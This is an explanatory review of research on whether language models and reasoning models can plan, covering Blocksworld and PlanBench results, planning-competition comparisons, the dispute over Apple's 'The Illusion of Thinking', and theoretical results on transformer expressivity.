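The 110 longer Blocksworld problems had 6 to 20 blocks and needed 20 to 40 actions. o1-preview solved 23.6% of them, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions. In one published failure, the blocks started in a single tower, with A at the bottom, followed by C, E, F, B and D. o1-preview set D aside, picked up B, and then tried to stack B on C while E was still on C. That illegal move was the fourth action in a 22-action plan.

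The fall from 97.8% to 23.6% may overstate the effect of length. The small problems were in English and the longer ones in PDDL, a switch that had halved GPT-4's zero-shot score. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that this early version of the model could write only a limited amount of reasoning, because the amount levelled off on harder problems.

In their follow-up study, Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 98.2% of the longer problems within seven rounds when a validator reported its errors back to it. Extra guesses must explain some of this gain, but they are unlikely to explain nearly all of it, because o1-preview had rarely solved the longest problems unaided. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the same help raised the number of problems it solved from 7 to 24 out of 55. LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best standard model in ordinary Blocksworld, had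 solved none of the Sokoban problems.

The researchers also made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, such as having block D on block C and C on D at once. o1-preview correctly labelled 27 as impossible. It gave an empty plan for 19 and a full but necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. In one case, its output included the argument that a goal should count as met because it had been true at some point during the plan.

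On problems written with random strings, o1-preview recognised only 16% of the impossible ones and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. This was a fair test because OpenAI had advertised the model's ability to spot unsolvable problems.

However, the prompt made it hard to give the right answer. It asked for a plan in PDDL and said, "Do not provide anything else in your answer." A model that followed this instruction had no clear way to indicate that no plan existed, and some of the 19 empty plans may have stood for that answer. The 54 full plans were still wrong, but a prompt that allowed "impossible" as an answer would have been a better test of whether the model could recognize an unsolvable problem.

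### Competition problems

By 2025, PlanBench's ordinary problems were too easy to distinguish between the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder ones. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 actions.

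Every model received the same prompt, which contained the rules and the problem in PDDL, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked their plans. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

The researchers compared the models with three conventional planners and gave each planner 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. Two of the planners, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks of the 2023 competition.

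| System | Type | Ordinary names (360) | Random strings (360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | standard model | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard model | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning model | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning model | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning model | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | reasoning model | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reasoning model | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | planner | 204 | 204 |
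| DecStar | planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more ordinary problems than any of the planners, and nearly as many disguised ones as the best planner. Its lead of 11 ordinary problems over Scorpion Maidu depends on two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches for children and collecting spanners, where it solved 89 problems to Scorpion Maidu's 53. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini solved 156.

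Each model attempted each problem only once, so small differences may also be luck. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 39 disguised with random strings, although the random strings are very unlikely to have made the puzzle easier.

None of this weakens the main result. In 2023, GPT-4 failed most problems with five blocks or fewer. Reasoning models now write valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for an elevator problem.

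GPT-4.1, a standard model, is a useful comparison for GPT-5, a reasoning model, because OpenAI released it only four months earlier. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary problems and no disguised ones, while GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary problems and 152 disguised ones. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement to GPT-5's training for reasoning. They are probably right, although the two models surely differ in other ways too.

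### Did the models recognise the puzzles?

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning to check whether it had identified the disguised domains. The model consistently identified four of the eight from their structure alone: Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (delivering packages by vehicle) and Floortile (robots painting a floor). It never identified the other four.

If recognition explained the high score, Gemini should have lost many more problems in the domains it did not recognise than in those it did. The next table totals the published results for each group of domains, with arrows pointing from the result with ordinary names to the result with random strings.

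| Model | Four domains Gemini recognised (180) | Four it did not (180) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |

Gemini lost seven problems in each group. In the domains it did not recognise, it solved 134 problems, compared with 129 for Scorpion Maidu and 142 for DecStar on the same problems. Gemini's successes there are the best evidence so far that a language model can plan from unfamiliar rules.

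R1 and GPT-5 lost a much larger share of their successes in the four domains that Gemini recognised than in the others. The ordinary names may have helped them recall strategies for well-known puzzles, which they could not recognise without those names. These domains may also be harder to keep track of when every name is a random string. The researchers checked only Gemini's reasoning for recognition, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

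The check could miss cases where a model recognises a puzzle without writing its name. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind doesn't publish its models' raw reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues may have read summaries, which could omit a passing mention of Sokoban.

### The cost in computation

o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 PlanBench problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. It took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem and 111 seconds on one with random strings. Fast Downward took a fraction of a second on either.

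The price soon fell. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) lists R1 at $2.07 per 100 problems, about a twentieth of o1-preview's price for almost the same Blocksworld score.

Reasoning models still need far more computing resources than conventional planners. R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Corrêa and colleagues limited each planner to one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory. The planners typically finished within seconds, and they might have solved more problems with resources closer to the models'.

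Disguised names also lengthen a model's reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments). Nukapotula and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, in their EvoPlan system. The deceptive words lengthened the model's reasoning so much that they had to raise its token limit before it could beat an earlier method's 70%. A low score on Mystery Blocksworld can therefore mean that the model reached its token limit before it finished.

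Some planning researchers now want language models to write planners instead of plans, partly because of high running costs. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue for having a model generate a solver for a whole family of problems. People can check the solver once and then run it cheaply, and the model doesn't have to plan reliably by itself.

### What still fails

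Optimal planning, which requires the shortest plan, remains a weakness. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan and say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the table-first method, which wastes moves whenever part of a tower is already in place.

Some models also struggle with the individual skills that planning requires. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) posed open-ended questions about actions and states, and most models scored below 65%. The researchers say that the models, including reasoning models, could not even reliably identify which actions were possible in a given state.

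A model could write a valid 200-step plan and still fail to list every possible action, because each step of a plan needs only one suitable action. A paper presented at a 2026 conference also probably tested models from 2025 or earlier.

Models have more trouble when the rules change. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one sentence to each problem. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to swap the red and blue blocks. The added sentence says that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block must move immediately afterwards. A correct plan must therefore pick up the yellow block and put it down again, which would otherwise be unnecessary.

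Such sentences often halved the models' success rates. Even the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro, saw its success rate fall by around 30%. When the researchers also disguised the names, the added sentences cut scores by two thirds or more.

These results suggest the models rely partly on the usual version of a puzzle, because a model that worked only from the prompt should cope with one extra rule. But some of the added sentences contradict the rest of the prompt. One says all three blocks start on the table, although the problem has already put the red block on the blue one. A model that follows the original description has misjudged which sentence takes priority, which isn't a failure of planning. Some of the altered problems also had no solution, which models were already bad at recognising.

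Some reasoning models still fail on long plans. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) simplified Sokoban so that the main difficulty was the number of moves, and performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than 25. Conventional planning tools helped only modestly. The researchers suspect that the models lose count of positions in a long row of characters, which would be a real limitation, though more in reading the map than in choosing a route.

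Some papers published in 2026 tested older models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* appeared in October 2026 but evaluates GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions. In the same month, Debnath and colleagues wrote that language models "remain unreliable" at planning, citing work from 2023, and tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a standard model from 2024. Both papers' results are informative about the models they tested, but not about the best models of 2026.

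Nobody seems to have published PlanBench or competition results for a model released in the second half of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles about topology, such as whether one shape encloses another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average of the models on the benchmark's planning tasks, scoring 82% on the easy level and 18% on the hard one. People scored almost 100% on the easy level. The puzzles test spatial understanding as well as planning, so GPT-6 Astra's low score on the hard ones doesn't show that it would fail at Blocksworld.

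### Are reasoning models a different kind of system?

The September 2024 paper on o1 was titled *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRM stands for "large reasoning model"). Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". On that view, their earlier claim had never covered systems like o1, so o1's success did not refute it.

The researchers had reasons for separating o1 from earlier models. OpenAI presented o1 as the start of a new series and reset its numbering to 1. The researchers also guessed that o1 did more than write text from left to right, and that it might explore several lines of reasoning before choosing one, much as the Go program AlphaGo explores moves. They said this was speculation, since OpenAI kept the details secret.

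R1 made that guess much less important. DeepSeek published its method, which was to train an ordinary language model by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. R1 writes one token after another, as GPT-4 does, with no separate search. Yet it solved 582 ordinary Blocksworld problems, almost as many as o1-preview's 587.

In April 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledged that a reasoning model's architecture is "still the same as that of any other LLM" and that only its probabilities differ. They drew a stronger distinction only for systems that carry out extra search while answering. In July 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic".

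The original claim can still hold in a narrower form, for models trained mainly to predict text and follow instructions. Kambhampati had argued that nothing in how language models were trained suggested that they could reason, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems changes that training substantially. The narrower category is reasonable, and GPT-4.1's results show that the difference between these models and reasoning models matters.

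However, Kambhampati and colleagues note that fine-tuning a second model on a reasoning model's correct answers can close most of the gap between them. A standard model can therefore become a reasoning model by imitating one, without any reinforcement learning of its own. How much of this training it needs to count as a reasoning model is partly a matter of definition.

Even the narrow claim is too strong for ordinary Blocksworld, because GPT-4 solved 82% of those problems with the AoT+ prompt. The claim fits the disguised problems better, although Qwen 2.5-72B solved 16 of 40 small problems in which every name had been replaced.

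### Did the goalposts move?

"LLMs can't plan" sounds like a claim about language models in general. If critics make that claim and then dismiss a model that does plan as not the relevant kind, others may reasonably suspect that they have narrowed the claim to avoid being proved wrong.

This charge is unfair to some of what Kambhampati's group did after o1's release. They published o1's success within a week and called it a "quantum improvement". They then tested o1 on longer problems, but they had tested GPT-4 on towers of up to 20 blocks months before o1 existed. Their question about guarantees was not new either, since they had long argued for pairing language models with validators.

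Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines*, an essay responding to a different critical study, says that "individual failures cannot be a proof of absence" and that small, contained problems are the way to establish whether a trait exists. By that standard, the 317 deceptive problems that o1-preview solved are better evidence about whether it could plan at all than its failures with 20 blocks. The longer problems show how far the ability extends, which matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

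The charge is stronger on retrieval. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that standard models' terrible scores on disguised problems showed that they were doing approximate retrieval. By that reasoning, steady scores on disguised problems should be evidence against retrieval, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6% of its successes when the problems were disguised. Yet Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that his working hypothesis for reasoning models was still approximate retrieval, which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

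Kambhampati and colleagues describe reasoning training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". During training, a checker separates good solutions from bad ones, and the model learns to produce text that resembles the good ones. After training, the model retrieves what the checker helped it find. On this account, a model could handle new names while still relying on retrieval, because it has practised on a huge variety of problems.

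This may be right, but it makes the retrieval hypothesis much harder to test. In 2023, the hypothesis predicted that new names would cause failure. It now seems compatible with either success or failure, unless its defenders specify which problems a retrieving model could not solve. One remaining prediction, from Kambhampati and colleagues, is that models will fail on problems much larger than those they trained on. Gemini's plans of several hundred steps show that any such limit is much higher than it was for GPT-4, but not that it is gone.

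Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that discussing what the models can do was more productive than dismissing a success because of how they achieved it. He is right for someone who only needs a valid plan, because VAL can check the plan however the model produced it. How the model reached its answer matters more when nobody can check that answer, or when the problem is unlike anything in training.

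### A forecast built on the failures

eggsyntax's June 2024 post shows why people outside planning research cared about Blocksworld. It called the generality of language models a "timeline crux", meaning that forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend on it. If language models could reason generally, making them larger might be enough. If they couldn't, researchers would need new ideas first, and that would probably take longer. The Blocksworld failures counted towards the longer forecast.

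o1-preview's results came out three months later, and that November eggsyntax revised the forecast, taking them as evidence that general reasoning was more likely. This was a sensible response, since the forecast had depended on what later language models would be able to do. It made little difference whether o1 was "really" a language model. If a change in training could overcome the failures in a few months, they were not much of an obstacle, whatever people called the result.

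### Why GPT-4's case is still open

o1's success is a counterexample to the claim that no language model can plan, but not to the claim that no prompt would have made GPT-4 plan, because o1 had training that GPT-4 lacked.

The reasoning models provide some indirect evidence about their predecessors. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, so it can't train a model on a problem the model never solves, however many times it tries. Kambhampati and colleagues make this point themselves, and say that the model underneath R1 could already produce plausible solutions before its reasoning training. So that model already had part of the ability, at least enough to give an occasional good answer.

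GPT-4 also gave occasional good answers, with 14 successes on 100 deceptive Mystery problems when it had 25 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning might have been able to build on these answers, but they fall far short of reliable planning, and R1's history is evidence about DeepSeek's model, not OpenAI's.

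## What did the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking" show?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. Critics soon found that some of the test puzzles had no solution and that the largest had solutions too long for the models to write out. Correcting these faults removed only some of the failures. Models of that time still could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, even though the answer would have fitted easily within the length limit. Later experiments suggest that the models had the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out.

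### The Apple study

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. No disk may rest on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding forward into the one empty square or jumping into it over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a form of Blocksworld.

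The researchers compared two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with versions that answer without reasoning first. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and no model could use tools such as a code interpreter. The researchers collected 25 answers for each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

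The reasoning models did better than the standard ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored about zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models collapsed at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. They collapsed on much shorter solutions in Checker Jumping, at four checkers of each colour (24 moves), and in River Crossing, at three pairs (11 moves). As the puzzles approached these sizes, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

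The Blocksworld results already suggest some caution. R1 solved only 44% of Apple's four-block puzzles, though it had solved 97% of PlanBench's problems, which have three to five blocks. Apple's version allows only three stacks, so a model can't start by spreading all the blocks out on the table. Shojaee and colleagues accepted any valid solution, but the prompt that critics quoted asked for the shortest one, which can be much harder to find. Either difference could have lowered the score.

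In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a scientist who has criticised neural networks since 1998, called the study "pretty devastating". He took it as more evidence that neural networks break down on problems unlike their training data. He granted that many people would also fail with eight disks, but replied that we build computers to be more reliable than people. These failures are a good reason not to rely on the models for long calculations, but a weaker reason to say they can't reason, since nobody would conclude that about a person who lost track during the 255 moves that eight disks require.

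### Puzzles with no solution

The clearest fault was in the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested such sizes and counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote.

The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called the comment a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes an account in which Lawsen describes it as "obvious satire" that many readers had taken seriously. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, cited this to dismiss the comment. But Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised paper.

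Lawsen also went too far in writing that the models had scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". The comment includes no count of how often they did so. OpenAI's o1-preview had correctly labelled only 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, so it would be surprising if the models had recognised most of the unsolvable problems they were given.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that their main finding still held, because most models had already failed with three pairs. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the puzzle, running each ten times. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. So not every reasoning model of 2025 failed with so few pairs.

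Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but this takes little planning. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. This never separates anyone from their own agent, so it can't break the safety rule. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle in which few sequences work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much planning the puzzle needs.

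### When does the length limit matter?

Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the length of the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to move to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* disks, then *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

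Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write one move. The table shows how much of the 64,000-token limit the answer alone would use.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

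Claude and the DeepSeek models could not have listed the moves for 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes after the criticism. Twelve disks may also have been too many for these models. The prompt told them to include the complete list of moves in both their reasoning and their answer, and writing 4,095 moves twice takes about 82,000 tokens.

As Marcus points out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the limit can't explain the failures with eight disks. Writing out the list of moves twice would take only 8% of it. In the first version of his comment, Lawsen calculated that models would reach the limit at six or seven disks, but he assumed that a model writes out the whole list again after every move. Readers objected that models don't do this, and Lawsen accepts in the revised version that the collapse came well before the limit.

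Lawsen also attributes failures to the models cutting long answers short. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This may explain some of the failures on the larger puzzles, but a model that only stopped early would leave a list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong ones. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, and with ten disks, around move 100.

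Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the length of the answers explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so no single answer was long. Gemini still failed consistently at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had difficulty with only four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

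Gemini solved most versions of River Crossing once the impossible puzzles were removed, but shortening the answers did not fix its failures in the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's original scores could not have shown this difference, because they counted impossible puzzles, answers that exceeded the length limit and wrong moves as the same failure.

### Many small mistakes

A long solution can fail even if a model gets nearly every move right. Suppose each move is correct with probability *p* and mistakes are independent. The chance of a perfect solution for *n* disks is *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. With *p* at 99.7%, a model would solve seven disks 68% of the time, eight disks 46%, nine disks 22% and ten disks 5%. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move.

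*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Its version of the test always used ten disks but varied how many of the first moves models had to write. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, in the way we would expect if small random errors were accumulating.

A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, though. Marcus reads the published graph as showing that Claude solved just under 80% of puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight. At the same error rate per move, it should have solved about 64% with eight. It must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle, perhaps because it had more disks to keep track of. Random word choice was not the main cause of the errors, since R1 did no better when the researchers turned the randomness off.

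If mistakes on single moves are the problem, catching them should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) made a separate request for every move. They repeated each request until one answer came up more often than the others by a large enough margin, and discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable. Their system completed more than a million moves, enough for 20 disks, without an error. Gemini had no such checks in the earlier test, so one wrong move ended the attempt.

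Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this usually holds in the Tower of Hanoi but not in Checker Jumping. They gave the models a complete strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. OpenAI's o4-mini got most steps right, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few steps wrong more than half the time, and more votes can't fix errors that frequent.

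The mistakes were often very simple. o4-mini would choose the right move and then leave out one R when it copied a long row of red checkers, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Monti and colleagues suspected similar miscounting in Sokoban. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but did not test this.

They did find another remedy. When several answers for the next step disagreed, their program prompted the model for the next eight steps from both the current position and the one before, then took a vote across the overlapping answers. With 12 checkers of each colour, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% with ordinary voting to 56%. GPT-5.2 reached 80% with 17 of each colour, a puzzle that takes 323 moves. Each attempt by o4-mini at a 195-move puzzle used about seven million tokens.

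These successes came from systems in which a program tracks the current position and decides which answers to accept, so they don't show that a model could write out the whole solution by itself. They do show that a model can fail to write it out because a few steps are unreliable, rather than because it lacks a method for solving the puzzle.

### Why didn't the algorithm help?

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers found this especially surprising because following a method should be easier than finding one. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, told Marcus that "all it has to do is follow the steps."

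The result is less surprising if the models could already write the method themselves. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a Lua program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Giving the method to a model that can already write it adds little, because the model still has to carry out hundreds of moves without error.

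After a critic objected that the models may have memorised the method for the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues ran the same test on Checker Jumping, which seems to be less familiar. But the method they supplied for that puzzle is a plain search, which tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it must still explore dead ends and remember them, so it still has most of the work to do. Pushkin and Abbé's strategy is much more useful because it tells the model how to recognise a losing position before moving into it.

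### Is writing a program the same ability?

A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi is more general than a list of moves because it works for any number of disks, but writing it takes much less work. The method has three steps: move the smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and move the smaller disks on top of it. A computer then keeps track of the disks and prints all 32,767 moves for a 15-disk puzzle.

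The program is also in many textbooks and online tutorials. Shojaee and colleagues give this as their reason for not allowing tools, since a model could reproduce a standard solution without understanding it. They and Marcus both compare the test to a maths exam, where the teacher knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Marcus also counts it as a victory for combining neural networks with conventional software, which he has long recommended, when a model solves the puzzle by writing a program.

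The exam comparison doesn't clearly favour their side. If a student stated the general method correctly and then slipped on line 40 of 255, a teacher would probably conclude that the student understood the method but was careless. To check whether the student had only memorised it, the teacher would change the question. The same test would work for a model. If it could write a correct program for a puzzle with new rules, recall would be a poor explanation of its success.

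Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without its tools when products like ChatGPT include a code interpreter. There is no good reason to do so if the goal is to solve the puzzle, and Katz and colleagues similarly propose that models write planners instead of plans. But a claim about what a model can do in its own written reasoning has to be tested without tools. Solving the puzzle by having the model write a program that someone else runs doesn't refute that claim.

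The reasoning models in Apple's study could apparently produce a general solution to the Tower of Hanoi, but they could not reliably write out the moves for eight disks. It was fair to conclude that they couldn't carry out long procedures accurately by themselves, but not that they couldn't work out how to solve the puzzle.

### Newer models and the same old fault

Reasoning models have since become much better at writing out long solutions. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, which is longer than the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The few hundred moves at which the models of early 2025 stopped were therefore not a fixed limit for reasoning models.

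In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable in River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, every model had failed by the fifth or sixth level.

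Utsho and colleagues argue that real reasoning should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But their own paper includes the formula for accumulating mistakes, which predicts a steep drop even when a model is equally reliable at every step.

Their Sudoku results are also a doubtful measure of ability. GPT-5 Pro solved only the easiest level, yet it passed all six levels of Boolean satisfiability, a similar kind of problem in which a solver has to find true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. The difference may lie in the answer format, because a Sudoku answer had to be a string of exactly 81 digits, and one missing digit meant failure. The researchers use "collapse" for any answer that was incomplete or that their program could not read, so the word covers formatting mistakes as well as failures to solve the puzzle. Asking GPT-5 Pro to write the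 same grids as nine numbered rows would be a simple way to test whether the format caused the failures.

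## Can theory settle what prompting cannot?

Theory has not shown that models like GPT-4 cannot plan. The known impossibility proofs cover models that write few or no intermediate steps before answering. Other proofs show that the same kind of network can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it can write enough intermediate steps. Research on training better explains why a model might plan badly, but it doesn't show that every prompt would fail.

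### What a proof would add

A prompt is an input to the model, so a proof about all inputs could cover every possible prompt. Similarly, nobody has to test every pair of even numbers to know that their sum is always even. If someone proved that no input leads a certain model to write correct plans, the elicitation asymmetry would no longer matter.

A proof that an architecture (the network's design, not its trained weights) can't solve certain planning problems would have to hold for every model with that design, which makes such a proof unlikely. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which read the text so far and produce one more token. The reasoning model R1 is a transformer, and it solved nearly all of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems. A valid proof that language models can't solve these problems would therefore need a condition beyond the architecture, such as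 a limit on how much the model writes.

### A fixed amount of work per token

Kambhampati and colleagues made the best-known argument of this kind, writing in 2024 that a system taking constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Search takes longer on harder problems, but a language model does about the same work for each token regardless of difficulty. Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No fixed amount of time is enough for every question of this type, yet the model answers hard ones as quickly as easy ones.

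The argument works for a one-token answer, but a plan has many tokens, and a model can write hundreds more before it starts the plan. Kambhampati and colleagues respond in a footnote that chain-of-thought prompting changes the original prompt or training. That is true, but elicitation means changing the prompt, so the argument can't show that no prompt would work. The argument applies best to GPT-4's zero-shot test, which left no room for written reasoning.

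Some researchers treat the fixed amount of computation per token as a flaw to fix. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to run several extra internal steps before choosing certain tokens, which substantially improved the models' results on mazes and Sudoku.

### What can a transformer compute if it writes first?

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how many intermediate tokens it writes. In the table, *n* is the input length.

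| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. It can't reliably follow a simple machine through a long series of state changes. |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best. It still can't tell whether a route connects two points in every network of one-way links. |
| In proportion to *n* | Follow any machine with a fixed number of states |
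| In proportion to *n*² | Solve the route problem |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* |

The central result is

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)).

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) intermediate tokens. In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote on its memory tape and which way it moved, so the text serves as the memory. For the next step, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's position, then retrieves the last symbol written there.

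The proof assumes an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. It must be able to attend equally to the best-matching earlier tokens and ignore the rest, and it uses a slightly modified version of a standard normalisation step. Growing precision may not be essential, since *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a later result in which intermediate tokens also let transformers of fixed precision and depth solve problems that require many sequential steps. The impossibility results in the first two rows depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

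Those impossibility results also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they can't explain failures with five blocks. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, which give only about 251,000 pairs of start and goal, and a large enough network could store an answer for each. Classical planning in general is probably harder than any problem in P, but that limits conventional planners just as much, and finding some valid plan in Blocksworld is easy by comparison.

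A more useful kind of theorem would give the minimum number of tokens a model must write to solve a problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) mentions work that calculates this minimum for several common problems. A similar result for planning could show that no transformer can solve problems of a given size within a given number of tokens, whatever the prompt.

### An existing model as a general computer

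Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that any real model has them. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested a released model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, without changing its weights. They wrote one prompt containing the 2,027 rules of a simple machine that can imitate any computer program. At each step, the model was given the rules and two symbols from a sequence, and had to reply with the one or two symbols that the matching rule required. The reply was added to the end of the sequence, and the window moved along by one symbol. Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

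In principle, Gemini 1.5 Pro could run a conventional planner such as Fast Downward, but this would take a huge number of steps. By the researchers' formula, moving one place to the right in a memory of 100 symbols takes 980,400 calls to the model. Something outside the model also has to store the sequence and move the window.

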